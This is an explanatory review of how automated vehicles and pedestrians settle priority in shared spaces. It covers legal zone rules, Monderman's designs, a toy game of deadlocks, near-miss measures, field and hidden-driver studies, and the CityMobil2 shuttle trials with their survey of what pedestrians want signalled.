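# Unclear right of way in shared spaces and external signals on automated vehicles

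## Unclear priority and how it becomes dangerous

Right of way, or priority, is the rule or shared expectation that settles which road user goes first when two paths cross. On an ordinary street, people can mostly tell who has priority from the street itself. A kerb shows where the carriageway begins, a zebra crossing gives pedestrians priority, and a red light stops one stream of traffic. A shared space is a low-speed street from which designers have largely removed kerbs, markings and signs, so users settle priority among themselves. Priority is also unclear at informal crossings, in passages too narrow for two vehicles, and at junctions where several drivers arrive together.

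Human drivers handle unclear right of way with small changes of speed, a look or a wave. An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself and nobody aboard is expected to watch the road, so it has no driver to look or wave. Shuttles and robotaxis of this kind already run in mixed traffic, where they share the road with human-driven vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Designers have proposed replacing the driver's cues with external signals, such as lights, displays, projections or sounds on the vehicle, meant for people outside it. Researchers call these signals external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). Whether they help depends on what goes wrong without them.

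### Where the law settles who goes first

Several European countries have streets that look like shared spaces but have a rule about who has priority. In a French *zone de rencontre* ("meeting zone"), pedestrians have priority over every vehicle except permanently guided ones such as trams. CFPSAA (2022), a confederation of French blind people's organisations, compared this zone with two others in the highway code. Pedestrians have the same priority in an *aire piétonne*, a pedestrian area that admits only cyclists and service vehicles. In a *zone 30*, which has a 30 km/h limit, the general rules of the road apply. A pedestrian can therefore lose priority by walking past a sign, and CFPSAA warned that advertising around the sign may hide it.

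Switzerland draws a similar line. In a *Begegnungszone* ("encounter zone"), where the limit is 20 km/h, pedestrians have priority but may not obstruct vehicles unnecessarily. In a 30 km/h zone, according to *Tempo-30-Zonen und Begegnungszonen*, a guide from the national motoring club TCS, pedestrians may cross anywhere because there are no zebra crossings, but they don't have priority. Even in the *Begegnungszone*, "unnecessarily" leaves some room for argument. A human driver makes a rough judgement about whether a group chatting in the road is being unreasonable, and an AV's developer would have to turn that judgement into a threshold.

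The Dutch *woonerf*, the oldest of the three, is a residential street open only to vehicles whose trip starts or ends there. *What is the difference between a 30km/h zone and a woonerf*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety research institute SWOV, dates it to 1976. The street has no pavement, pedestrians may walk and play across its full width, and the limit is 15 km/h. SWOV describes pedestrians as having a right to use the whole street, which is narrower than the priority often attributed to them, and gives the junctions inside the woonerf no designated priority. VVN (1993), the Dutch road-safety association, listed rules that mostly concern drivers: whoever comes from the right goes first, including cyclists and horse riders, and anyone turning into or out of a driveway must let everyone else pass, including pedestrians.

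Dutch law sets the woonerf limit at "walking pace" without giving a figure. According to the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2012), the 15 km/h figure comes from a 1999 Supreme Court ruling, which accepted it as the lowest speed a motor vehicle can technically hold. That is about three and a half times a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, a difference that matters for the timing example below.

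A shared space in the British sense has no clear rule about who has priority. In their review *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, Brill, Payre and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of the term. They quote the UK Department for Transport's version, in which users "share the space rather than follow the clearly defined rules" of a conventional street. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as for all road users to share the street with equal rights. That is a good aim for a town square, but it leaves unclear which of two people on a collision course should stop.

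How unclear things get depends on the layout. Brill and colleagues take over three categories from the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT), the British professional body for highway engineers:

- A pedestrian prioritised street has no well-defined carriageway, so nobody assumes that people on foot need a driver's consent to cross.
- An informal street keeps a visible carriageway but has few or no signals and formal crossings.
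- An enhanced street is a conventional street with the clutter cleared away. Its traffic lights and give-way markings stay.

The informal street is probably the hardest of these for an AV. The carriageway can make drivers think the space is theirs, and without crossings, pedestrians have no obvious place to claim it.

### Uncertainty as a design tool

Shared spaces leave priority unclear on purpose. In 1982 Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic engineer, became road safety investigator in Oudehaske, where several people had recently died in traffic and budget cuts had ended plans for conventional traffic calming. He removed signs and street furniture, leaving a flat surface on which travellers had to negotiate. Vehicle speeds fell by 40 per cent, according to Project for Public Spaces' *Hans Monderman*. In 2001 he did the same at the Laweiplein, a crowded four-way intersection in the town of Drachten,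 removing the traffic lights and nearly every other control. That project made his name, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008). The European Union then launched a research programme on shared space to build on his work, according to an obituary by Hamilton-Baillie (2017). Monderman liked to demonstrate the result by walking backwards into the traffic with his arms folded. Drivers slowed or stopped for him without honking, according to Time's *Signal Failure*.

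Monderman reasoned that signs and markings assure drivers that the road is theirs and that nothing can happen to them while they obey. Without that assurance, they "stop looking at signs and start looking at other people", a remark quoted in CNU's *Traffic engineer Hans Monderman is stirring debate*. Road Safety GB's *Councils told to ‘pause’ shared space schemes* describes the British version of the theory, in which drivers slow down because they are uncertain who has priority.

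The accident figures in its favour are encouraging but based on few collisions. De Kaden, another junction in Drachten, has no signals and gives no stream of traffic the right of way. Works That Work's *Space for People, Not for Cars* reports 30 collisions there, four of them with injuries, in the seven years before the redesign, and four collisions, none with injuries, in the two years after. The rate fell from about 4.3 collisions a year to 2. The lack of injuries is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the earlier rate of four injury collisions in seven years, a two-year period would have none by chance about one time in three.

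The theory also depends on a human driver who gets nervous. Software sets an AV's speed, so unclear priority slows it only if its developers have designed it to. Monderman's walk worked because the driver of each car saw a man in the road and felt obliged to respond. An AV may well stop for him too, but he couldn't look at a driver's face to judge whether it would. Brill and colleagues expect many of the first automated pods, small vehicles that rarely exceed 20 mph, to run in shared spaces on university campuses and in city centres.

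### The objection from blind pedestrians

Negotiating priority by eye excludes people who cannot see. Someone with a cane or a guide dog relies on a kerb to know where the pavement ends, and on a controlled crossing to know when the traffic has stopped. A level surface without crossings removes both. According to Road Safety GB, the Royal National Institute of Blind People told the BBC that shared space had turned some high streets into "no go zones" for visually impaired people.

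The government heard the complaint well before anyone acted on it. In *Shared Space*, a letter to the leaders of English councils, it pointed to *Accidents by Design*, a critical report by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, and repeated that level surfaces in particular can create barriers for some groups. The National Federation of the Blind of the UK campaigned alongside Holmes and wanted kerbs and controlled crossings back. In April 2018 it sent the prime minister a petition backed by 48 other organisations, according to Highways Magazine.

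Sighted people also had doubts. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier British studies in which pedestrians reported anxiety around fast vehicles and at peak hours, and drivers reported unease around children and older people. Some pedestrians kept using dedicated crossings even when this made their route longer. The detours are stronger evidence than the reported anxiety, because people gave up time to use the crossings. However, a study in central Auckland found that more pedestrians came, and stayed longer, after the city converted streets to shared space. People may enjoy a street more and still not like crossing it, so the two results are compatible.

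In its *Inclusive Transport Strategy* of 25 July 2018, Britain's Department for Transport asked councils to pause any level-surface scheme still at the design stage. It also suspended its own guidance on shared space, Local Transport Note 1/11, as TransportXtra's *Shared space projects suspended by government* reported. Two months later, two ministers narrowed the request in a letter to council chief executives, *Shared space schemes* (Malthouse and Ghani, 2018). The request now applied to busy places such as high streets and town centres, but not to quiet residential streets or schemes that had already reached a planning application.

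The ministers also did not ask councils to stop removing traffic signals, signs or crossings as part of other schemes, although they did ask them to consider how blind people would manage without formal crossings. The pause was about the missing kerb. Unclear priority, which AVs have to deal with, remained an ordinary design choice.

Lightwood's *Shared Spaces* (2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, confirmed that the pause "is still the position" and left changes to existing streets to local authorities. In January 2026 the department was still finalising its revised street design manual, according to CIHT's *Department for Transport set to Update Manual for Streets* (2026). Active Travel England's *About shared spaces*, the current official advice in England, suggests them only for new residential developments with few properties and no through traffic. Britain is therefore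 likely to build few new shared spaces on busy streets for now, but the existing ones remain, and AVs may have to drive through them.

### Both go, or both wait

When nothing settles which of two road users has priority, both may go, and then they collide or one of them has to brake hard. They may also end up in a deadlock, in which each waits for the other to go.

A toy game shows how the two failures are connected. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to traffic data. A pedestrian and a vehicle reach the same spot, and each decides whether to go or wait without seeing the other's decision. The game is symmetric, so the table gives the payoffs for only one of them.

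| | The other goes | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **You go** | −100 (collision) | 0 (you pass first) |
| **You wait** | −1 (short delay) | −2 (standstill) |

The game has two stable outcomes in which one player goes and the other waits. In either one, neither player gains by switching alone. A priority rule works by picking one of the two in advance.

Without a rule, the players cannot tell which of the two outcomes they are in, and they are left with the third equilibrium, in which each goes with some probability *p*. Players will mix the two choices only if going and waiting have the same expected payoff. The expected payoff is −100*p* for going and −1 × *p* − 2 × (1 − *p*), or *p* − 2, for waiting. Setting the two equal gives *p* = 2/101, so each player goes about 2 per cent of the time. Both wait in (99/101)², or about 96 per cent, of encounters. Both go in (2/101)², or about 1 in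 2,550. In the remaining 4 per cent or so, exactly one goes, as should happen.

The average payoff in this equilibrium is −1.98 for each player. A player who always has to wait under a clear rule gets −1, so even the party the rule always disfavours does better than it would with no rule. This is a reasonable argument for having a rule, whichever party it favours.

A larger penalty for collisions makes it less likely that both players go and more likely that both wait. With a penalty of −1,000 instead of −100, each player goes about 0.2 per cent of the time, both go about once in 250,000 encounters, and both wait in 99.6 per cent. A company that makes its vehicles extremely averse to collisions should expect them to get stuck more often.

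A standstill is also unsafe, because sooner or later somebody tries again. If the two players in the original game kept choosing afresh, with the same probabilities, until at least one moved, they would need about 25 rounds on average, and 1 in 100 of these standoffs would end with both going. This calculation holds the probabilities fixed, but a game with repeated rounds has its own equilibrium, and impatience would change the numbers. Most people have experienced a harmless version in a corridor, when two people stop for each other and then step the same way.

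Real road users differ from these players mainly in that they can watch each other move before committing, which removes most of the deadlocks in the 96 per cent. A vehicle that always yields would settle who goes first, but people who learned of the habit could exploit it. A priority rule can also cause a deadlock, as when four cars reach a German junction at once and each must yield to the car on its right.

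There is some evidence that missing information plays a part in collisions. Brill and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed about 53 per cent of the pedestrian collisions it covered, and 35 per cent of the cyclist collisions, to safety information that nobody signalled to the pedestrian or cyclist or that the person failed to recognise. Because the figures combine these two problems, they don't show how many collisions an extra light on the vehicle could prevent. It could help where information was missing, but it might do nothing for someone who had the information and failed to recognise it. The same review predicts that standstills between AVs and pedestrians or cyclists will become more common.

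### What a pedestrian can see, and when

A vehicle's speed, braking and position are motion cues, which researchers also call implicit communication. These cues help other road users only if they come early enough, and at low speed the clearest ones can come very late.

Suppose an AV is travelling at 15 km/h (4.17 m/s) and a pedestrian is waiting to cross 15 metres ahead of it. The lane is 5 metres wide and the pedestrian walks at 1.2 m/s. The vehicle figures come from *Effect of eHMI on pedestrian road crossing behavior in shared space* (Feng, Farah and van Arem, 2023), a virtual-reality experiment in which the car braked at 2.5 m/s². At that rate, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 4.17² / (2 × 2.5), or about 3.5 metres.

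The AV can therefore travel at full speed for 11.5 of the 15 metres, or about 2.8 seconds, and still stop in time. During those 2.8 seconds, a vehicle that will yield looks the same as one that won't. Crossing the lane takes about 4.2 seconds. A pedestrian who steps out at once has walked 3.3 metres, two thirds of the way across, before the AV begins to brake. One who waits for the braking to begin reaches the far side after about 7 seconds instead of 4.2.

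This is the worst case for a vehicle that does stop, and a considerate developer would avoid it. The car in the experiment by Feng and colleagues slowed earlier, from 15 to 10 km/h once it came within 15 metres. An AV could also brake evenly over the whole distance, at only 0.6 m/s², but it would then need 7.2 seconds to stop. In the first second it would lose just 2 km/h, which someone at the roadside may easily miss. Early motion cues tend to be faint, and that is the best argument for adding a light.

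External signals fall into three groups according to what they tell people:

- An intent signal shows what the vehicle is about to do, for example that it will yield.
- A mode signal, or marker lamp, shows only that the vehicle is driving itself.
- An instruction tells the other person what to do, such as WALK.

In the toy game, an intent signal works like a priority rule if people believe it, because it shows one player's move and leaves the other with an obvious reply. A mode signal shows no move, but it may still change what people expect if they have learned how such vehicles behave. An instruction goes further than an intent signal because it applies to all the traffic on the street, including a human driver in the next lane who has not agreed to stop. Some real designs combine these types. Feng and colleagues put a green pedestrian figure on the windscreen as both an intent signal and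 an instruction, to show that the vehicle would yield and that the person could cross.

### Counting near misses

Collisions at these speeds are rare, so a trial lasting a few weeks may well record none, with or without signals. Researchers instead look for critical situations, encounters that will end in a collision unless someone immediately brakes or swerves hard. They commonly use two measures to find these situations in street video.

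Time to collision is the time left before two road users hit each other if both keep their present speed and direction. For someone standing in the path of the AV above, 15 metres ahead of it, that is 3.6 seconds. If the vehicle brakes as late as it can, the figure is down to 0.8 seconds when the braking begins, and it keeps falling towards zero as the vehicle rolls to a halt just short of the person. On paper this looks like an emergency, although the software planned the stop all along and used perhaps a third of the braking a car can manage on dry asphalt. The person in front of it may well have felt that it was an emergency too. (Readers of the experiment by Feng and colleagues should know that "TTC", the usual abbreviation for this measure, there means time to cross.)

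Post-encroachment time is the gap between the moment one road user leaves the area where their paths overlap and the moment the other arrives in it. Suppose the pedestrian sets off when the AV is 15 metres away and the AV does not slow down. If the vehicle is 2 metres wide and keeps to the middle of the lane, the pedestrian is clear of its path after 3.5 metres, or 2.9 seconds, and the vehicle arrives at 3.6 seconds, so the post-encroachment time is 0.7 seconds. This measure can be calculated without guessing what would have happened if nobody had reacted, but it misses encounters in which the vehicle brakes hard and stops short, because the vehicle then reaches the overlap late or not at all.

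Time to collision and post-encroachment time do not detect a deadlock, because two road users who have both stopped are not on course to collide and neither has entered the place where their paths cross. In a study that reports only near misses, a vehicle that freezes in front of every pedestrian will appear perfectly safe, so researchers have to time the delays separately.

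## How people settle who goes first without signals

An AV has no driver to wave or nod. How much this matters depends on how often human drivers make these gestures and how much pedestrians rely on them. Researchers have studied this on ordinary roads, in shared spaces and in trials with cars that only appear to be driverless.

### Gestures are rare at ordinary crossings

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, counted gestures and signals at six crossing places without traffic lights. Three were junctions in Leeds, Athens and Munich. The other three, all in Munich, were a traffic island, a zebra crossing and a stretch of road where people jaywalk. The speed limit was generally 50 km/h. At each place, one observer watched a pedestrian while another watched the driver, and both described what they saw into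 a voice recorder. The researchers observed 989 pedestrians and kept the 701 cases in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same spot at about the same time.

No driver honked, and only two flashed their lights. About 4 per cent of drivers and about 6 per cent of pedestrians made a hand gesture, but 89 per cent of pedestrians turned to look at the approaching vehicle.

An interviewer also stopped 144 pedestrians at the three junctions and asked what had helped them decide to cross. In Leeds and Athens, people relied more on cues from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, than on cues from the driver, and about half said they had used no cues from the driver. The Munich answers showed no such difference, but only 14 people answered there. Across the three cities, 27 per cent said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross.

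That last figure comes entirely from what people remembered. The observers had planned to record eye contact themselves but gave up after a pilot because they could not tell with certainty when it happened. The study is therefore good evidence that visible gestures are rare, but weak evidence about glances. The driver had priority at five of the six places and the pedestrian had it at the sixth, a zebra crossing, so there was less to negotiate than in a plaza without kerbs.

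Lee and colleagues infer that AVs may have little need for explicit signals on roads like these. They also suggest that an AV can let someone cross by slowing down without stopping, since drivers slowed for pedestrians more often than they stopped. They expect more explicit communication at lower speeds, at short distances and in deadlocks, the situations where priority is usually unclear.

### Who gives way in a shared space

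Some of the same researchers tested that expectation at the car park of Leeds railway station (Uttley, Lee and colleagues, 2020, *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*). They treated the car park as a shared space because drivers and pedestrians cross it in all directions, mostly below 25 km/h, and settle priority among themselves. Over four days in December 2017, observers recorded 66 encounters between a pedestrian and a driver and 124 between two drivers.

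Gestures were more common than at the road crossings but still unusual. Pedestrians used their hands in 17 per cent of encounters, and drivers in 12 per cent of those where the observers could see the driver, mostly to say thank you or to show who should go. The pedestrian went first in 43 of the 66 encounters and the driver in 13. In the other ten, neither had to adjust. Drivers went first in 13 of the 48 encounters with people walking alone and in none of the 18 with groups.

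The pedestrian's gaze changed what the driver did next:

| | Driver kept speed | Driver slowed without stopping | Driver stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian looked towards the driver** | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| **Pedestrian did not look** | 4 | 15 | 4 |

Uttley and colleagues suggest that a look from the pedestrian prompts the driver to decide clearly whether to stop or carry on, and that a driver who gets no look slows down while working out whether the pedestrian has noticed the car. This is plausible, but the observers did not record where the pedestrian was standing, and a driver will stop for someone already in the car's path whichever way that person is facing. Looking made no measurable difference to who went first.

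Drivers signalled to each other more often, in a third of their encounters, mostly with turn indicators. When only the driver the observers had picked beforehand signalled, that driver went first in 11 of 25 encounters, compared with 12 of 84 when neither driver signalled. Uttley and colleagues take this as support for external signals on AVs. The comparison overstates the signal's effect, though, because a driver who indicates in a car park is often already turning into a space, and the other car would have to wait anyway.

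The Sydney study by Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite about who yields. It used 5.6 hours of video from 52 drives across the University of Sydney campus between March 2018 and April 2019. A visible human drove the filming vehicle, a small electric one that looked like a golf cart with sensors, at about 2 metres per second through two pedestrian areas and an underground car park. The lead author went through the first half of the video twice, labelling each reaction as it appeared. After a workshop with her co-authors, she applied improved labels to the second half, and after another workshop she relabelled everything with the final set.

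People on foot gave way to the vehicle in 170 of the 304 encounters, or 56 per cent. Pedestrians changed their path in 108 encounters and stopped to let the vehicle pass in 22, and people who were standing around made way in 40. In most of the other encounters, people just kept looking at the vehicle. Pedestrians waved it through in only two.

Pedestrians usually went first in a Leeds car park and usually gave way on a Sydney campus, although the campus was friendlier to pedestrians. Part of the difference comes from the coding, because Wang and colleagues counted an encounter only if a pedestrian reacted to the vehicle. But the Sydney driver also kept moving, adjusting steering and speed to keep a distance, and stopped only when somebody blocked the way. People seem to have adjusted to that. If so, a developer who sets an AV's driving style for a shared space also partly decides who has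 priority there.

The same policy sometimes failed. Wang and colleagues list 40 "critical situations", a broader category than the near misses defined above because it includes encounters that were only delayed. In 29 of the 40, the pedestrian was using a phone and noticed the vehicle late, and in most of those cases the pedestrian moved abruptly. Motion cues also fail when the pedestrian does not see the vehicle at all. In one case, a wheelchair user and two helpers blocked a narrow entrance, unaware of the vehicle behind them. The driver did not use the horn, to avoid disturbing the campus, and waited two and a half minutes until a passer-by asked the three to move.

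### Cars that seem to have no driver

These studies all involved human drivers whom pedestrians could in principle see. In hidden-driver trials, by contrast, a concealed person drives a car that looks driverless.

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised their driver as a car seat. The costume was a frame of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, with see-through black fabric around the head. The driver wore black gloves and steered by the bottom of the wheel, out of sight. The team added sensors to the roof and front of a Volkswagen e-Golf as props, along with stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

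The researchers drove the car out of a car park on the Stanford campus, across a pavement on which pedestrians have the right of way. A coordinator with a radio timed each approach so that the car arrived just as someone was about to cross. They also drove it round a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Over three days they filmed 67 people, 49 of them at the car park, and interviewed 30.

Of those 30, 24 had noticed that the driver's seat was empty, four were unsure and two had not noticed. Nearly everybody crossed as they would in front of any car. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided it, both by walking around it on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and then edged forward again just as the pedestrian was about to step out. The team saw other people pause or slow down when this happened but did not count them.

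Most interviewees were also pleased with the car, and 19 of the 22 who answered said it had done what they expected. People who stop for an interview about a driverless car probably like driverless cars more than those who walk on. The video does not have that bias, but the team did not film the same car with a visible driver for comparison, so they could easily have missed small delays. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, call the result questionable because the campus speed limit was very low and the car posed little threat.

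For *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Moore, Currano and colleagues took a similar disguised car into everyday traffic, again without any external signal. Everyone crossed in front of it. Some were surprised, and others never noticed that the car was unusual. Moore's Stanford thesis on the same kind of fieldwork, *The design of implicit pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions*, reports that "many" did not notice. It concludes that motion and engine sound can be enough at crosswalks, but adds that this does not cover all crossing situations.

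Pedestrians can cross without checking on the driver, as the people who didn't notice show. But because those people took the car for an ordinary one, their behavior is not evidence of how people act around a car they know to be driverless.

Pedestrians' reactions have been less consistently calm in later trials. In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li, Currano and colleagues ran a trial with 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians did change their behaviour around the car. Wang and colleagues review other trials, including one in which pedestrians avoided the driverless vehicle and another in which people deliberately blocked its way or shouted abuse at it.

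*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent trials, with more than ten hours of video, 520 pedestrians and 64 survey responses. The car carried three prototype external signals with human-like elements, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of motion. Most of this work also deals with people who cross a vehicle's path, whereas people in a shared space often walk towards the vehicle, ahead of it or beside it. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse) notes that few data exist on how pedestrians behave when they pass an AV.

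### When the driver's eyes do matter

Other experiments suggest that pedestrians care a good deal about the person behind the wheel. For a 2015 thesis at Chalmers University in Sweden, Lagström and Lundgren used a right-hand-drive car with a dummy steering wheel on the left. Pedestrians did not notice that the person on the right was driving. The person at the dummy wheel made eye contact, looked straight ahead, talked on the phone, read a newspaper or slept.

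According to Rasouli and Tsotsos, everyone crossed when the car was stopping and the apparent driver made eye contact. Twenty per cent did not cross when the apparent driver was on the phone, and 60 per cent did not when that person was reading a newspaper or the driver's seat was empty. This effect is far larger than any in the Stanford trial.

Rasouli and Tsotsos describe what pedestrians did, but *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), which appears to summarise the same experiment, describes what they "indicated" they would do and gives their reason, which was that nobody had confirmed seeing them. If the second description is right, part of the gap between the Swedish and Stanford results is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do.

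The newspaper is also a poor stand-in for automation. A pedestrian who sees someone reading at the wheel will most likely think a human is driving badly, so refusing to cross is sensible. The empty seat is a fairer test, and it deterred just as many people. As far as either summary shows, Lagström and Lundgren's car had no sensors or stickers to explain the empty seat, whereas the Stanford car had both. People may accept a missing driver more readily when they can see why the driver is missing.

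Sucha, Dostal and Risser (2017), whom Uttley and colleagues cite, found that at marked crossings, eye contact, a wave or a flash of the headlights from the driver influenced pedestrians' decisions to cross. In a field experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015), drivers also stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. There was no such advantage in the Leeds car park. A person standing at a crossing clearly wants to cross, so a stare adds pressure, but in a car park a look may mean only that the person has seen the car.

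Rothenbücher and colleagues distinguish two purposes of eye contact. Pedestrians use it to put pressure on a driver, which is pointless with software unless its developers have written it to give in to a stare. They also use it to find out whether the driver has seen them, which still matters when there is no driver. The team assume that people coped at Stanford because they already manage without eye contact at night and whenever they cannot see into a car. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* examines that assumption directly, using photographs of an approaching vehicle in nine kinds of lighting to test when a pedestrian can see the driver.

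### Slowing early, stopping short, edging forward

If pedestrians mostly watch the vehicle, its motion can serve as a signal, and drivers already use it this way. In a study by Várhelyi (1998), cited by Rothenbücher and colleagues, drivers approaching a zebra crossing used high speed to show that they would not give way. At a busy crossing, a driver may creep forward into the crowd to go first. Slowing well before the crossing offers the pedestrian the chance to go first, and stopping a few metres short makes the offer clearer because the driver would need time to take it back.

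A car's movement counts as communication only if the pedestrian sees it as a response to their own presence. *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) makes this point in an experiment where a car approached in several scripted ways. Participants made 328 crossing attempts. In the 263 attempts that did not involve approaches designed to discourage crossing, they crossed in front of the car about 82 per cent of the time. Nobody can get hurt in virtual reality, so the rate is probably higher than it would be on a street.

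*Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a review, reports that pedestrians felt comfortable and started crossing quickly when approaching vehicles slowed early and braked lightly. It identifies distance and time to collision as the most important motion cues, and adds that people combine several cues rather than rely on one. People therefore respond to light braking if it comes early enough, which is somewhat more encouraging than the earlier arithmetic on faint early braking suggested.

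Cyclists and pedestrians also use engine noise to locate a vehicle and guess what it will do. Electric vehicles are nearly silent at low speed, and Moore, Currano and Sirkin point out in *Sound Decisions* that this has proved dangerous. A synthetic motor sound can let people hear an AV slow down.

### Planning with the pedestrian's reaction in mind

A planner is the part of an AV's software that chooses its path and speed. A simple one predicts where the pedestrian will walk and then fits the vehicle's motion around the prediction. This goes wrong at a kerb, because whether the pedestrian walks depends on what the vehicle does. An interaction-aware planner deals with this in four steps:

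1. It draws up several candidate motions, such as keeping speed, easing off or stopping.
2. For each one, it predicts how the pedestrian is likely to respond to that motion.
3. It scores the results for safety, delay and comfort, and picks the best.
4. It carries out only the first fraction of a second of the chosen motion, then looks again and repeats the process.

The benefit can be calculated for the AV in the earlier example, which is 15 metres from a waiting pedestrian and approaching at 15 km/h. Suppose the pedestrian needs one second to react to braking and the vehicle accelerates gently, at 1 m/s².

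If the AV brakes as late as it can, the pedestrian clears its path after about 6.7 seconds. By then the AV has stopped and must accelerate from rest, so it loses about 5.2 seconds compared with driving straight through.

Suppose instead that the AV immediately slows to 10 km/h at 1 m/s². The pedestrian starts after one second and is clear at 3.9 seconds. The AV reaches the crossing point at about 5.1 seconds without stopping and loses only 1.7 seconds. Slowing early is better for both of them. If the pedestrian doesn't cross, the AV still loses only 1.7 seconds, and at 10 km/h it can stop within about 1.5 metres if the person steps out late.

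This result depends on whose delay the planner tries to minimize. Suppose it counts only the AV's own. Keeping speed causes no delay if the pedestrian waits and 5.2 seconds if the AV has to stop, while easing off causes 1.7 seconds either way. The planner will then ease off only if the estimated chance of having to stop is more than about one in three. In a place where most people step aside, as they did in Sydney, such a planner would learn not to slow down, and pedestrians would learn to wait. The developer can prevent this by including the pedestrian's delay in the score, but choosing its weight amounts to deciding who should normally go first.

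A planner also needs realistic predictions of how people respond. Scripted cars are of limited use for this because they never react to a pedestrian's hesitation. Yang's doctoral thesis at Leeds includes a 2024 study that links simulators so that a human driver and a human pedestrian can respond to each other on the same virtual road.

### Why slowing down is ambiguous

Pedestrians often can't tell why a vehicle is slowing, although all of this assumes that they can. A car may slow to let someone cross, or because of a queue ahead, a turn, or a person further along the pavement. Lee and colleagues' observers noted the apparent reason each time a vehicle slowed, and the reasons varied a great deal from place to place. The last column is calculated from their counts.

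| Place | Slowed for the pedestrian under observation | Slowed for other pedestrians or traffic | Share that slowed for that pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds junction | 59 | 136 | 30% |
| Athens junction | 36 | 39 | 48% |
| Munich traffic island | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Munich junction | 23 | 12 | 66% |
| Munich zebra crossing | 52 | 4 | 93% |

The shares are rough because a vehicle could have several reasons for slowing, and the observers had to judge those reasons from outside, as a pedestrian does. Still, a pedestrian who assumed that a slowing car was giving way to them would have been right about nine times in ten at the zebra crossing, but less than half the time at the Leeds junction. Braking is easier to interpret at the zebra crossing because it has a clear priority rule. Motion cues are therefore hardest to interpret where priority is unclear, which is also where people need them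 most.

A vehicle may also slow because its driver is undecided. This is how Uttley and colleagues explain the car park result, in which 15 of the 23 drivers whom the pedestrian did not look at slowed without stopping. A pedestrian who then looks up may take the slowing as an offer to go first, although the driver is still waiting to see what the pedestrian will do. If the pedestrian also waits, the result is a deadlock. An AV may well slow for the same reason, when its software's prediction of the pedestrian's path is uncertain, and to a pedestrian this looks the same as yielding.

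Misreadings of this kind probably contribute to many collisions. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012), cited by Uttley and colleagues, analysed collisions involving vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. In 70 per cent of cases, the person had seen the vehicle but misunderstood the situation or chose the wrong action.

A full stop is clearer than slowing down, though researchers disagree about how much pedestrians need one. Lee and colleagues cite two studies, one of them their own, in which people tended to cross only after the vehicle had fully stopped, and two others in which people often set off earlier. Even a stop can mislead if the vehicle then moves again, as the car with the hidden driver did on the second day at Stanford. One pedestrian there told the interviewers, "I waited for a while to see what it's going to do". The pedestrian then started to cross, but stopped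 and waited again when the car began to move.

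## Driverless shuttles among pedestrians: the CityMobil2 trials

Between 2014 and 2016 the EU project CityMobil2 ran small buses in seven European cities, including La Rochelle in France, Lausanne in Switzerland and Trikala in Greece. Unlike the cars in the hidden-driver trials, which only looked driverless, these buses steered and braked themselves. The project had two fleets of six ten-passenger shuttles, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Polis' *Read CityMobil2 final publication* reports that they covered more than 25,000 kilometres and carried more than 60,000 people.

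### Slow, on a fixed line, with an operator aboard

The Trikala shuttle was 5 metres long and 1.5 metres wide. It used GPS and a laser map to find its position, and laser and ultrasound sensors to detect obstacles, according to the Hellenic Parliament's *Driverless bus on the way in Trikala* (2015). Its top speed was 20 km/h. In La Rochelle the limit was 10 km/h, and Polis (2015) reports no accidents there in more than four months. Video from the two cities later showed actual speeds of 7 to 14 km/h.

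Each shuttle followed a programmed line and could not steer around anything in its way, so it had to stop and wait. *Implementing Automated Vehicles in Urban Public Transportation* (Antonakopoulou, 2018) notes that a trained operator rode along to deal with obstacles such as parked cars, and that Trikala had a second operator in a control centre. On a busy seaside promenade in Sardinia, the shuttle got into deadlocks with people who did not move.

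The cities had settled much of the priority question in advance. La Rochelle put traffic lights at six crossings to give the shuttle priority, although most of the 1.7-kilometre route was a wide shared space. In Trikala, the shuttle had its own lane for most of its 2.5-kilometre route, had priority at every junction and did not have to obey the traffic lights. The Lausanne shuttle ran on a university campus with few cars.

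### What riders said they wanted

Merat, Louw and colleagues (2018) surveyed 664 pedestrians and cyclists (vulnerable road users, or VRUs) in the three cities for *What externally presented information do VRUs require*. All had shared the street with a shuttle and ridden in one at least once. Respondents looked at two photographs of a shuttle near pedestrians, one with a marked lane and one without, and said who had priority in each.

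Without lane markings, most people in all three cities thought they had priority over the shuttle. With a marked lane, most thought the shuttle did, although opinion in Trikala was more divided. People also felt somewhat safer around the shuttle when there was a marked lane. In their answers, at least, people treated the markings as a priority rule. The photographs came from La Rochelle, so people in the other two cities may never have walked on the street they were judging.

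The survey then asked how important it was to learn five things from the shuttle, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

| What the shuttle would tell people | Without road markings | With road markings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is turning | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Whether it is stopping | 3.99 | 3.88 |
| Whether it has detected me | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| Whether it is going to start moving | 3.88 | 3.84 |
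| How fast it is going | 3.64 | 3.60 |

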